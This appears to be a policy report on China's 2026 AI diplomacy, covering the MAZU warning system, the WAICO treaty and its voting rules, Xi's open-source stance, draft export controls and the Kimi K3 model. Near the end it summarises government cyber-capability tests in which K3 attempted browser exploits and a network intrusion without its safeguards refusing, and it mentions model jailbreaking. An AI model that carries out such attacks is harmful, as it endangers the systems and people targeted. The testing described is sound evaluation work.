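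The evidence for MAZU's accuracy is mostly favourable cases. Ruben Wamuni, a forecaster in Papua New Guinea, told China Economic Net that the AI model correctly captured how the winds over Port Moresby rose and fell during Cyclone Maila in April. Furrukh Bashir of Pakistan's weather service said that better rainfall analysis in the 2026 monsoon season gave the authorities extra days to organise evacuations. Their accounts are useful because both men know the system from their work, but they were speaking to Chinese state media about a gift from China. Individual successes also don't show how often the system's forecasts are wrong.

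People's Daily's *China's MAZU initiative expands global access to AI-powered early warnings* (2026) claims "industry-leading forecasting accuracy" without giving a figure. The head of a Shanghai weather centre, quoted by the Fujian government (2026), was more specific, saying that local AI models had raised the average warning time for severe storms to over four hours. That figure would be more informative with a false alarm rate, because a system can warn earlier simply by warning more often, and people stop listening if too many storms fail to arrive. A proper test would compare MAZU's hits, misses and false alarms in one country with those of the forecasts that country already had.

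AI models may struggle with extreme storms, the events that matter most, because they learn from a past that contains few of them and tend to predict something closer to the average. *Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), calls this the "smoothing effect". *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a different Chinese model, matched the leading European model on overall accuracy but did worse on typhoons that abruptly changed course. MAZU shows conventional forecasts beside the AI ones, which gives its users some protection. The Chinese agency's chief engineer, Pan Jinjun, acknowledged that extreme samples are scarce and that AI models must become more reliable before forecasters can fully trust them.

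An accurate warning saves lives only if it reaches people in time. MAZU supports the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative, which aims to protect everyone by the end of 2027. China's deadline for its 30 countries is more than three years after that. Many of those countries will also need more weather stations, sirens and shelters, which software cannot replace.

### What the United States and other donors offer

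The main American offer is commercial. In July 2025, three days before Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, Trump signed an executive order on exporting the "American AI technology stack". Under the order, groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The US government can support a package with loans, guarantees, investment or technical advice. One of the order's stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In February 2026 the administration created Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that would send volunteers to help partner countries use American AI.

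A government that wants a national data centre and can borrow for it may find the American packages more useful than anything Xi announced, because they include chips, which China's training courses do not provide. A poorer government has less to gain, because it would have to repay the loan. The United States also closed USAID, its foreign aid agency and the body best placed to offer AI as aid, in the same month that Trump signed the order.

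The Chinese and American programmes are more alike than they look. Chinese companies also sell chips, networks and cloud services abroad, and the cooperation centres help them find customers. China presents its offer as a public good and puts less emphasis on sales, which the American government openly seeks.

Other donors tend to spend more on local research. In 2023 Britain announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners, partly to support AI laboratories at African universities. That comes closer to correcting the gap in who builds AI, though £80 million would pay for only a small part of one large commercial data centre. In October 2025 the European weather forecasting centre made its real-time forecast data free for anyone to reuse. MAZU's advantage is that it combines such forecasts with satellite images, local data and training, so a small weather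 office doesn't need to build its own system.

### Does the offer create dependence?

Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, thinks the popularity of open Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the full set of chips, cloud services, models and applications. She sees WAICO, which will also work on capacity-building, as another way of pushing the Global South towards that stack.

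Dependence usually develops gradually. Officials learn one supplier's tools, engineers connect local data to them, and other agencies start to rely on the results. After some years, changing suppliers would mean retraining staff and rebuilding systems, even if the original product was free. The supplier can then raise prices, or threaten to withdraw the service in a political dispute. Online users of MAZU need China's servers and satellites every day. The new box works without a constant connection, but a weather office using it would still rely on China for upgrades.

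Chinese academics make the same argument about the existing order. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance writes that unequal access to computing power, data and talent makes the Global South more technologically dependent and leaves it subject to rules that others have made. The same concern seems to apply to dependence on Chinese technology. A critique in Tech Policy Press applies the concern more broadly, arguing that the UN's own vision for AI entrenches the concentration of power that the UN's scientific panel warned about.

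The reply is that many countries have no independent option to give up. Schaefer herself notes that developing countries cannot afford the leading American models and are wary of joining institutions they didn't help to build. She calls the Chinese offer more attractive than most of Beijing's earlier ones. American supply has also become less predictable. George Chen of The Asia Group told Nikkei that uncertainty over export controls on Anthropic's Claude lets China present itself as the more stable partner. The later November rule on chips for Southeast Asia and Brazil probably strengthened that argument.

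Each side's case applies more to some of China's offers than to others. A country that has downloaded an open model can keep using it if relations with Beijing turn bad, and a trained engineer can use the same skills on American or Indian software. A national cloud or telecoms network is much harder to replace. MAZU is in between, since its users can keep their own forecasters and still get European data directly. A weather office with no warning system probably takes less risk by relying on a Chinese one than by facing the next flood without one.

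## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and who joined it?

WAICO, one of the "international public goods" Xi listed, is meant to be a permanent body with members, staff and a budget. It did not yet legally exist when Xi told the conference that it had "come into being". Twenty-nine governments had signed its founding agreement the day before, but the agreement takes effect only after some of them ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding. By early November 2026, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify.

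### From a proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025 and gave few details. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, which would remain the "main channel" for governing AI.

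Xi promoted the plan at the APEC summit in November 2025. On 17 June 2026, at the press conference for the white paper on global governance, officials said they were speeding up preparations, according to CGTN (2026). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that they also invited all parties to join. Before the signing ceremony a month later, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which drew on Reuters. The governments must have settled the text in private, so outsiders can't tell which states China approached or what changes they requested.

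Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July, and UN secretary-general António Guterres attended. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Esther Dweck, the minister for public management, represented Brazil and appears in a photograph of the ceremony in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

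Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists who signed for each: ministers for Brunei and Togo, the acting head of its embassy for Vietnam, and ambassadors for the other five.

On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision. The state newspaper Economic Daily presented this as proof of China's commitment, arguing that cooperation on AI governance could not wait and that China had acted in under four months. But the Standing Committee does not normally reject treaties that the leadership sends it, so its speed shows little about how other countries will act. Many of them have parliaments that may take longer or ask what membership will cost.

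### What the agreement sets up

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article in a blog post, Magliveras (2026). The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to everyone, to widen international cooperation, to narrow the AI divide, and to deal jointly with AI's risks. The second includes creating a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI, which fits China's complaint that American export controls punish companies for their nationality. WAICO may work only on civilian AI.

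Under Article 3, the organisation would run a platform that matches supply and demand among members, help them build capacity, and coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. It would also encourage open-source development and work with the UN and other international organisations.

On the matching platform, a health ministry that needs software to read X-rays could, for example, describe what it wants, and a company or institute in another member country could offer it. China has far more AI companies than any other signatory, so most matches would probably send Chinese products abroad.

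WAICO's two organs are the Council, which makes decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, with regard to "equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement doesn't set out the chairperson's powers. The Council can create working groups and subsidiary bodies. It can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. A hesitant government could therefore attend meetings without joining.

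Members pay an annual contribution on a scale that the Council sets. The Council starts from the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. It may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of the UPU puzzling. One advantage is that almost every country already has a place on the UPU's scale, so the founders did not have to negotiate a new one.

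WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. That safeguard will matter if a company that sells AI to developing countries offers to pay for a programme that advises those countries on what to buy.

A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice, but still owes any unpaid contributions.

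### Three ratifications are enough

The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. This low threshold lets WAICO open quickly, but possibly with very few members, which would affect how it votes.

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it fails "after every effort has been exhausted", it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A session is valid only if two-thirds of all members attend. The table shows the smallest number of votes that could pass a decision if every member present voted.

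| States that have ratified | Members that must attend | Votes needed at that attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras puts the number of votes needed to pass a decision at 13 with 29 members and at one with three members. Both figures are slightly too low, because two-thirds of 20 is more than 13 and two-thirds of two is more than one. A single vote could pass a decision only if the other member present abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes.

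His underlying worry is still reasonable. Three states could start the organisation, elect its first chairperson and adopt its procedural and financial rules while the others were still waiting for their parliaments. China has ratified, so it will take part in those decisions. Magliveras describes no Chinese veto and no weighted voting, so a full membership could outvote China. But the states that ratify early will have shaped the organisation before the others join, and the Secretariat will work in a Chinese city.

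WAICO had not begun regular operations by November. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and described the organisation as still in preparation, according to Xinhua. If no other country had ratified the agreement in the three days since China's legislature voted, it still needed two more ratifications.

WAICO also had no known leader. SESEC wrote in August that the organisation was still settling its leadership, and Xinhua did not mention a chairperson or head of the Secretariat in its report of Guo's remarks. China's previous international organisation, the mediation body in Hong Kong, opened five months after governments signed its convention. WAICO would have had to open in mid-December to match that.

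### Who signed

The Chinese government calls all the signatories founding members, including those that have not yet ratified. SESEC's August list has 37 of them, with Russia grouped under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
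| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A 38th country joined between August and November. Guo gave the new total but did not name the country, and neither did Xinhua or Economic Daily when they repeated the figure. It may be one of the absent countries discussed below.

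The membership most closely resembles that of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). Nine of the SCO's ten members have signed, all except India. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members and most of the BRICS countries have also signed. Several signatories, including Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, have been under American sanctions for years and have obvious reasons to want a source of technology that the United States doesn't control.

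But the signatories include countries that aren't hostile to the United States. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* correctly observes that no strongly Western-aligned country has joined, but Brazil, Kenya, Pakistan and Indonesia all work with Washington on security as well as with Beijing. Serbia and Georgia have applied to join the European Union. Vietnam disputes parts of the South China Sea with China and has long tried to avoid depending on any one great power. Signing probably let these countries keep an option open without giving up much.

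The Chinese centre that SESEC cites estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. The population estimate is high, since the countries have about 3.3 billion people, or roughly 40% of the world's total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

Most signatories have little AI industry of their own, and only China has companies whose models compete with the best American ones. This imbalance suits an organisation for training and assistance, but it leaves the other members with few experts to send to a working group on technical standards. Chinese engineers could end up writing most of the draft standards even if every member has an equal vote.

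### Who stayed out

Thailand is the most surprising absence from the 37. Its prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony and congratulated the organisers on the signing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Singapore and the Philippines, which have both taken part in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, are also absent.

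India sent officials of joint secretary rank to the conference but did not sign. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to the state of India-China relations. It also points out that Indian companies already use cheap Chinese models, even as the government keeps its distance from WAICO. China reportedly plans to promote WAICO through BRICS and the SCO. India belongs to both and cannot easily leave them, so it will keep encountering the proposal there.

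Of the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf, only Oman has signed. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates matter most among the other five because they have the money and electricity to build very large data centres. They want to fill them with American chips, which Washington licenses, and joining a Chinese organisation could make those chips harder to get.

Nigeria and Egypt, two of Africa's three most populous countries, have not signed. Neither have Mexico, Argentina, Colombia or any Pacific island state. No member of the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies has signed. Judging by attendance figures from the Shanghai Municipal Government, many governments attended the conference but did not sign.

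Western governments probably stay away from WAICO mainly because they distrust China and already have other places to discuss AI. Magliveras suggests that Western states will never be interested, if only because they already have binding rules of their own, such as the EU's AI Act, but that can't be the main reason. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed AI laws in late 2025 and still signed, and nothing in the agreement requires a member to give up its own legislation.

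So far there is little sign that countries are penalized for joining. The American chip rule of November affected three signatories, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, but it applied equally to Singapore and Thailand, which had not signed.

### Can WAICO bind its members or set standards?

The Council can make binding decisions on WAICO's own affairs, especially members' contributions. Its power over how members regulate AI is much less clear. The functions in Article 3 are to coordinate, promote, encourage and share, and they don't include inspecting a member's AI systems, hearing complaints or punishing a breach.

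Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. Members would have to accept that the Council's general power to make decisions extends to their domestic policy, and they would probably resist because they value sovereignty so highly. They could more easily negotiate a separate treaty and let each government choose whether to sign it.

Before the signing, an article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, built on China's proposal to describe a hypothetical, much stronger WAICO with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. It compared the organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The founding governments tasked the real WAICO with coordinating standards but gave it no inspectors.

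WAICO can still influence standards even though it cannot impose them. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a format for exchanging data or a test that a speech-recognition system must pass. Most are voluntary, but they become hard to avoid when governments write them into purchasing rules or regulations, because a supplier that doesn't comply cannot sell. For example, if a WAICO working group recommended a test and a dozen ministries adopted it, companies whose products already passed would have a head start.

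The members seem to expect some work of this kind. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian listed "technical standards" among the things China wants countries to align. Six members of the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, had also signed. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) puts "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's functions. That goes further, because harmonising standards means adopting the same ones, whereas coordinating them can mean only that countries explain their rules to one another.

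Common standards could help a small country compare products and make its hospital software more likely to exchange data with a neighbour's. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, sees a possible safety benefit too. In the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she writes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing, users of those models around the world would benefit.

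### How it differs from the OECD's partnership and the UN's bodies

Analysts most often compare WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). France and Canada led the creation of GPAI in 2020, and in 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Its members support the OECD's AI principles, which are not legally binding. GPAI brings officials and experts together to produce research and policy advice. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI aimed at developing countries.

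The two overlap more than that description suggests. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had joined GPAI before they signed the WAICO agreement, and Serbia hosted a GPAI summit in December 2024. These governments evidently don't think they have to choose between them. India's World calls this "forum shopping", which means taking each issue to the organisation that suits the state best.

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies of its own in August 2025 under resolution 79/325. One is a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it. Magliveras points out that neither can make binding rules and that governments are not discussing a UN treaty on AI.

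| Body | Who takes part | Main work | Power over national AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | States that ratify its agreement | Training, matching suppliers with users, coordinating rules and standards | None stated |
| GPAI | OECD countries and others that support its AI principles | Research and policy advice | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Assessing evidence | None |
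| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and civil society | Discussion | None |

None of the four can force a government to change its AI policy. Unlike the others, WAICO is based on a treaty and has a mandate to arrange practical projects, including commercial ones. The UN's bodies have the advantage that every country already belongs to the UN, while about a fifth of the UN's 193 members have signed WAICO's treaty.

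Companies, researchers and campaigners take part in GPAI's work and in the UN dialogue, but they have no formal seat in WAICO. According to SESEC, only states can be members, and only states and intergovernmental organisations can be observers. Companies can still give WAICO money.

### A rival, a route for Chinese standards, or an aid agency?

On the day of the speech, a reporter asked Lin how WAICO would relate to the UN's work on AI. Lin replied that China was "committed to advancing global AI governance under the UN framework" and supported the UN's existing agreements, but he did not describe any link between the organisations. WAICO's agreement is a little more specific, listing the promotion of "convergence" with the UN process as one of its functions. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental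 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

By contrast, China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), a summary of a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described WAICO as part of a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. The two accounts can be reconciled, because China could use a separate organisation to agree positions with friendly governments, which could then take those positions to the UN together. Magliveras attributes a version of this argument to Basu (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper published two months before the signing. Blablová also expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

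In her DigiChina comment, Kendra Schaefer calls WAICO "a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies" such as GPAI. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that China's model of digital governance puts state control ahead of human rights. He says WAICO can make this model seem normal by training officials and building networks, and that members could then defend the model in more influential organisations. He thinks European governments should treat Serbia's signature as a warning, though he considers China's bid for leadership more aspiration than impact so far.

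Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, doubts that China wants to redesign all of AI governance. According to India's World, he describes its strategy as "selective shaping", focused on areas where it has an advantage, such as technical standards and coalitions of developing countries. Blablová agrees that Chinese norms may spread through WAICO, but expects them to spread through equipment and models rather than documents. A ministry that installs a Chinese system also adopts its default settings, its data formats and its makers' decisions about what it may say.

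She also thinks analysts are mistaken to start by treating WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms. On present evidence, it looks to her more like a way to bring together aid and cooperation that China already carries out with individual countries. Official statements have moved in that direction. In 2025 Ma said the organisation would begin by drafting guidelines, whereas in November 2026 Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. TNW reported that an Asian diplomat had told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through this kind of help.

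China's existing aid complicates this reading. Of the eight countries with a customised version of China's MAZU weather-warning system, only Pakistan and Ethiopia were among the 37 signatories, so China can evidently deliver help without WAICO, even to countries that haven't joined. Unless the organisation brings in new money or expertise, it will mainly add a regular meeting where recipients can discuss the help as a group. That could still be useful, because a small state bargaining alone with Beijing has little influence over what it gets.

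President Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Schaefer wrote that she would not be convinced it was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries signed. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, a sizeable economy that is wary of China, but they included no rich democracy and none of the large developing countries that had held back. Signing also commits a government to little. If Brazil or Indonesia ratified and paid its share, that would be much better evidence that countries other than China want the organisation to work.

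## What does Xi's backing for open source commit China to?

Xi's support for open source takes up one clause of the speech. In the first of his four points, he asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (鼓励开源开放、合作共享). He did not promise that any Chinese model would stay open, or that the government would let companies publish the next one. None of his three promises to developing countries includes access to a model. He ended by saying China was "ready to be more open", but he was talking about cooperation in general.

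Some took the speech as a bigger commitment. Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had framed China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina collection, concluded more cautiously that China wasn't ready to abandon open source "just yet".

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's speech did not settle China's policy on open-weight models. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's AI plan of July 2017, whose drafters could not have foreseen today's language models. They used it to mean sharing software and technical advances between industries. In 2026 the phrase also covers open weights, but it keeps its older, vaguer sense. Xi also called for security and human control immediately after endorsing openness. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance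 them.

### Why open weights suit Beijing and Chinese companies

Open weights have spread Chinese technology more widely than spending could easily have done. Businesses around the world use DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen in their daily work. Webster suggests that these users may come to think better of China, and that some may buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also undercut the high prices that big American companies depend on, which may appeal to officials who resent American chip controls.

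A start-up can get noticed by publishing its models' weights. Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed and attracted little interest, according to the blog Interconnected. It then opened the weights of later versions. American programmers gradually found that these worked well and cost little, and by July 2026 Moonshot was on the front page of the New York Times.

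Openness also helps with the shortage of chips, which makes it hard for a Chinese company to train its next model and serve its users at the same time. Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new customers when demand surged in July. If a company publishes its model's weights, other companies can serve users on their own machines. Some foreign customers would refuse to send confidential data to a Chinese company's computers but will run a Chinese model on their own.

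### What works against openness

The main commercial problem is that other companies can earn money from a model they did not pay to train. Schaefer points out that training costs rise with each generation, and so does the temptation to keep the best models closed and charge for them. Alibaba has already tried this, offering the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud.

Misuse is a harder problem for the government. A company can block dangerous users from a closed model that it runs, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Webster doubts the common assumption among observers that the Communist Party would eventually ban open models because dissidents might use them. People in China need to verify their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, developers build some political restrictions into the weights, and the most capable models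 can require millions of dollars of hardware. A dissident who got a model running would still have to reach the public through platforms that the state monitors. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger for a crackdown.

Officials also worry about losing know-how. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Publishing a model's weights gives away much more than selling one company, because any competitor can study the design and build on it. Rebecca Arcesati, another DigiChina contributor, says it is unclear whether Beijing's interest in restricting open models comes from fear of unsafe AI or of losing know-how.

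### From private talks to draft export controls

When Xi spoke, the government was already considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 8 July, nine days before the speech, describes meetings between officials and technology companies over the previous month. The commerce ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. They discussed restricting both closed and more open models, including some that the companies had not yet released. One person familiar with the talks said officials had also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

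At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers, the Straits Times reported. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would be barred from public release or kept inside China. An official journal of China's highest court published a summary, which gives the idea some standing but doesn't make it policy.

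The government published its own proposal on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The AI entries include technology for models, agents and computing clusters. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

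The draft controls would apply when someone deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when a foreign customer uses it through an application programming interface (API), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An API is a connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, said websites and mobile apps would also be exempt.

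Under the draft, therefore, a company that publishes its model's weights has to deal with the export authorities, while one that keeps its weights in China and sells answers over the internet can operate as before. This is hard to reconcile with a request to encourage open source, though it makes sense if the aim is to let Chinese companies earn money abroad without giving away the technology. The draft also came three months after Xi objected to the overuse of national security in AI.

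The early effects were mild. Companies had to register certain exports in advance while the ministries worked on the final list. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also became public that month.

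By December the government had decided less than the July reports suggested it might. It was known to have drafted a list and introduced a duty to register, and at least two companies had registered. Chinese developers were still publishing models, but officials now had a procedure they could use to delay or refuse a release. The draft's entry on malicious code could apply broadly, because almost any model that writes good software can also write some harmful software. Its scope depends on whether officials apply it only to specialised hacking tools or to general models as well.

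### How Kimi K3 works, and how open it is

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best test of what Chinese openness means in practice. The company released the model through its own service on 16 July, promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and published them on that date.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters. To reduce the computation needed to run it, Moonshot's engineers used a "mixture of experts" design, which divides much of the network into 896 smaller parts. For each piece of text, a routing step chooses 16 of them, and two more always run. Only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, are active at a time. These details come from *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of the model.

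K3 also needs less computation for long documents. An ordinary language model compares each new piece of text with all the earlier pieces, which takes more computation as the text grows. K3 replaces this in 69 of its 93 layers with Kimi Delta Attention, a method that keeps a running summary of fixed size. The other 24 layers make the fuller comparison, which helps the model recover exact details. K3 can accept about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Moonshot AI says its design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2.

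These methods reduce the computation K3 needs but not the memory, because any of the experts may be needed next. The model's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so a user would need about a dozen Nvidia H200 chips just to hold them. Dell lists K3 for a server built around Nvidia's B300, a chip so powerful that Washington would not normally license its export to China. So foreign companies can buy better hardware for running K3 than Moonshot can legally import.

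K3's licence is more restrictive than Xi's words about sharing might suggest. A company can use K3 internally without paying. But if it sells access to AI models as a service, and its group has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. For K2, Moonshot asked only that very large users display the model's name. Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it.

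K3 is an open-weight model rather than an open-source one, because its licence does not let just anyone sell the model as a service, as an open-source licence would. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently using the narrower term in its own materials. The Beijing Municipal Government was less careful, using "open-source" even in the title of *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

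On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This is a little surprising for a model that anyone can download, because sellers of a free product usually undercut one another. Agreements with Moonshot may have limited the competition, but one day of prices is weak evidence.

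### How close was K3 to the American models?

In July K3 came close to the best American models on general tasks. It scored 57.1 on an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and ranked fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It was also the first open model to top WebDev Arena, a web development ranking.

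Moonshot published a long table of comparisons with American models, but its staff ran many of the tests. The company took the scores below from outside leaderboards and testing firms.

| Test (July 2026) | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 67.3 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 58.7 | 60.2 | 56.1 |
| Finance Agent v2, financial analysis | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
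| Legal Research Bench, legal research | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional work (rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |

The last row uses a rating system like the one in chess. A 61-point gap means Fable 5 is expected to beat K3 in about 59% of direct comparisons.

Some of Moonshot's own tests make K3 look better than they should. On SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. But Moonshot discloses in a footnote that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks. Anthropic's safeguards pass some sensitive requests to a weaker model, so Fable 5's score partly reflects that model's performance.

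K3 was much further behind in hacking. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, they gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it in 20 cases on average.

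The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in this field. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into, but the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small and poorly defended systems on its own once it had initial access.

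K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the comparison of skill is fair. But ordinary users get the American models with those safeguards on, while K3 effectively has none.

Webster thinks results like these may help explain why Beijing has tolerated open releases. Chinese officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model for cybersecurity specialists, because Washington might use it to find weaknesses in Chinese systems. An open Chinese model with the same ability would let anyone do the same, so Beijing would have less reason to tolerate open releases.

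Leading open models had moved closer to closed ones in hacking during 2026, even before K3, according to the British institute AISI. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the finding in the newsletter *Import AI 465*. AISI based it on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and planned to test K3 in the same way once the weights were public.

All these figures are from the summer. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models, while K3 was still Moonshot's latest major model, so the table no longer shows how far apart the best Chinese and American models are.

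Chinese developers were also struggling to keep up their pace. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model about the size of K3, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It instead released GLM-5.4, a quarter of the size, which Z.ai says performs as well as models three or four times as large. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models. People familiar with the company said it expected to wait a year or more if the new American rule on remote computing cut off its access to chips abroad.

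### Did the government arrange the timing?

Moonshot released K3 on the day 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, one day before Xi praised open source. The DigiChina collection called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference, but its only evidence was the dates. Nobody has produced an instruction to Moonshot, or a statement from an official or employee that the government chose the day.

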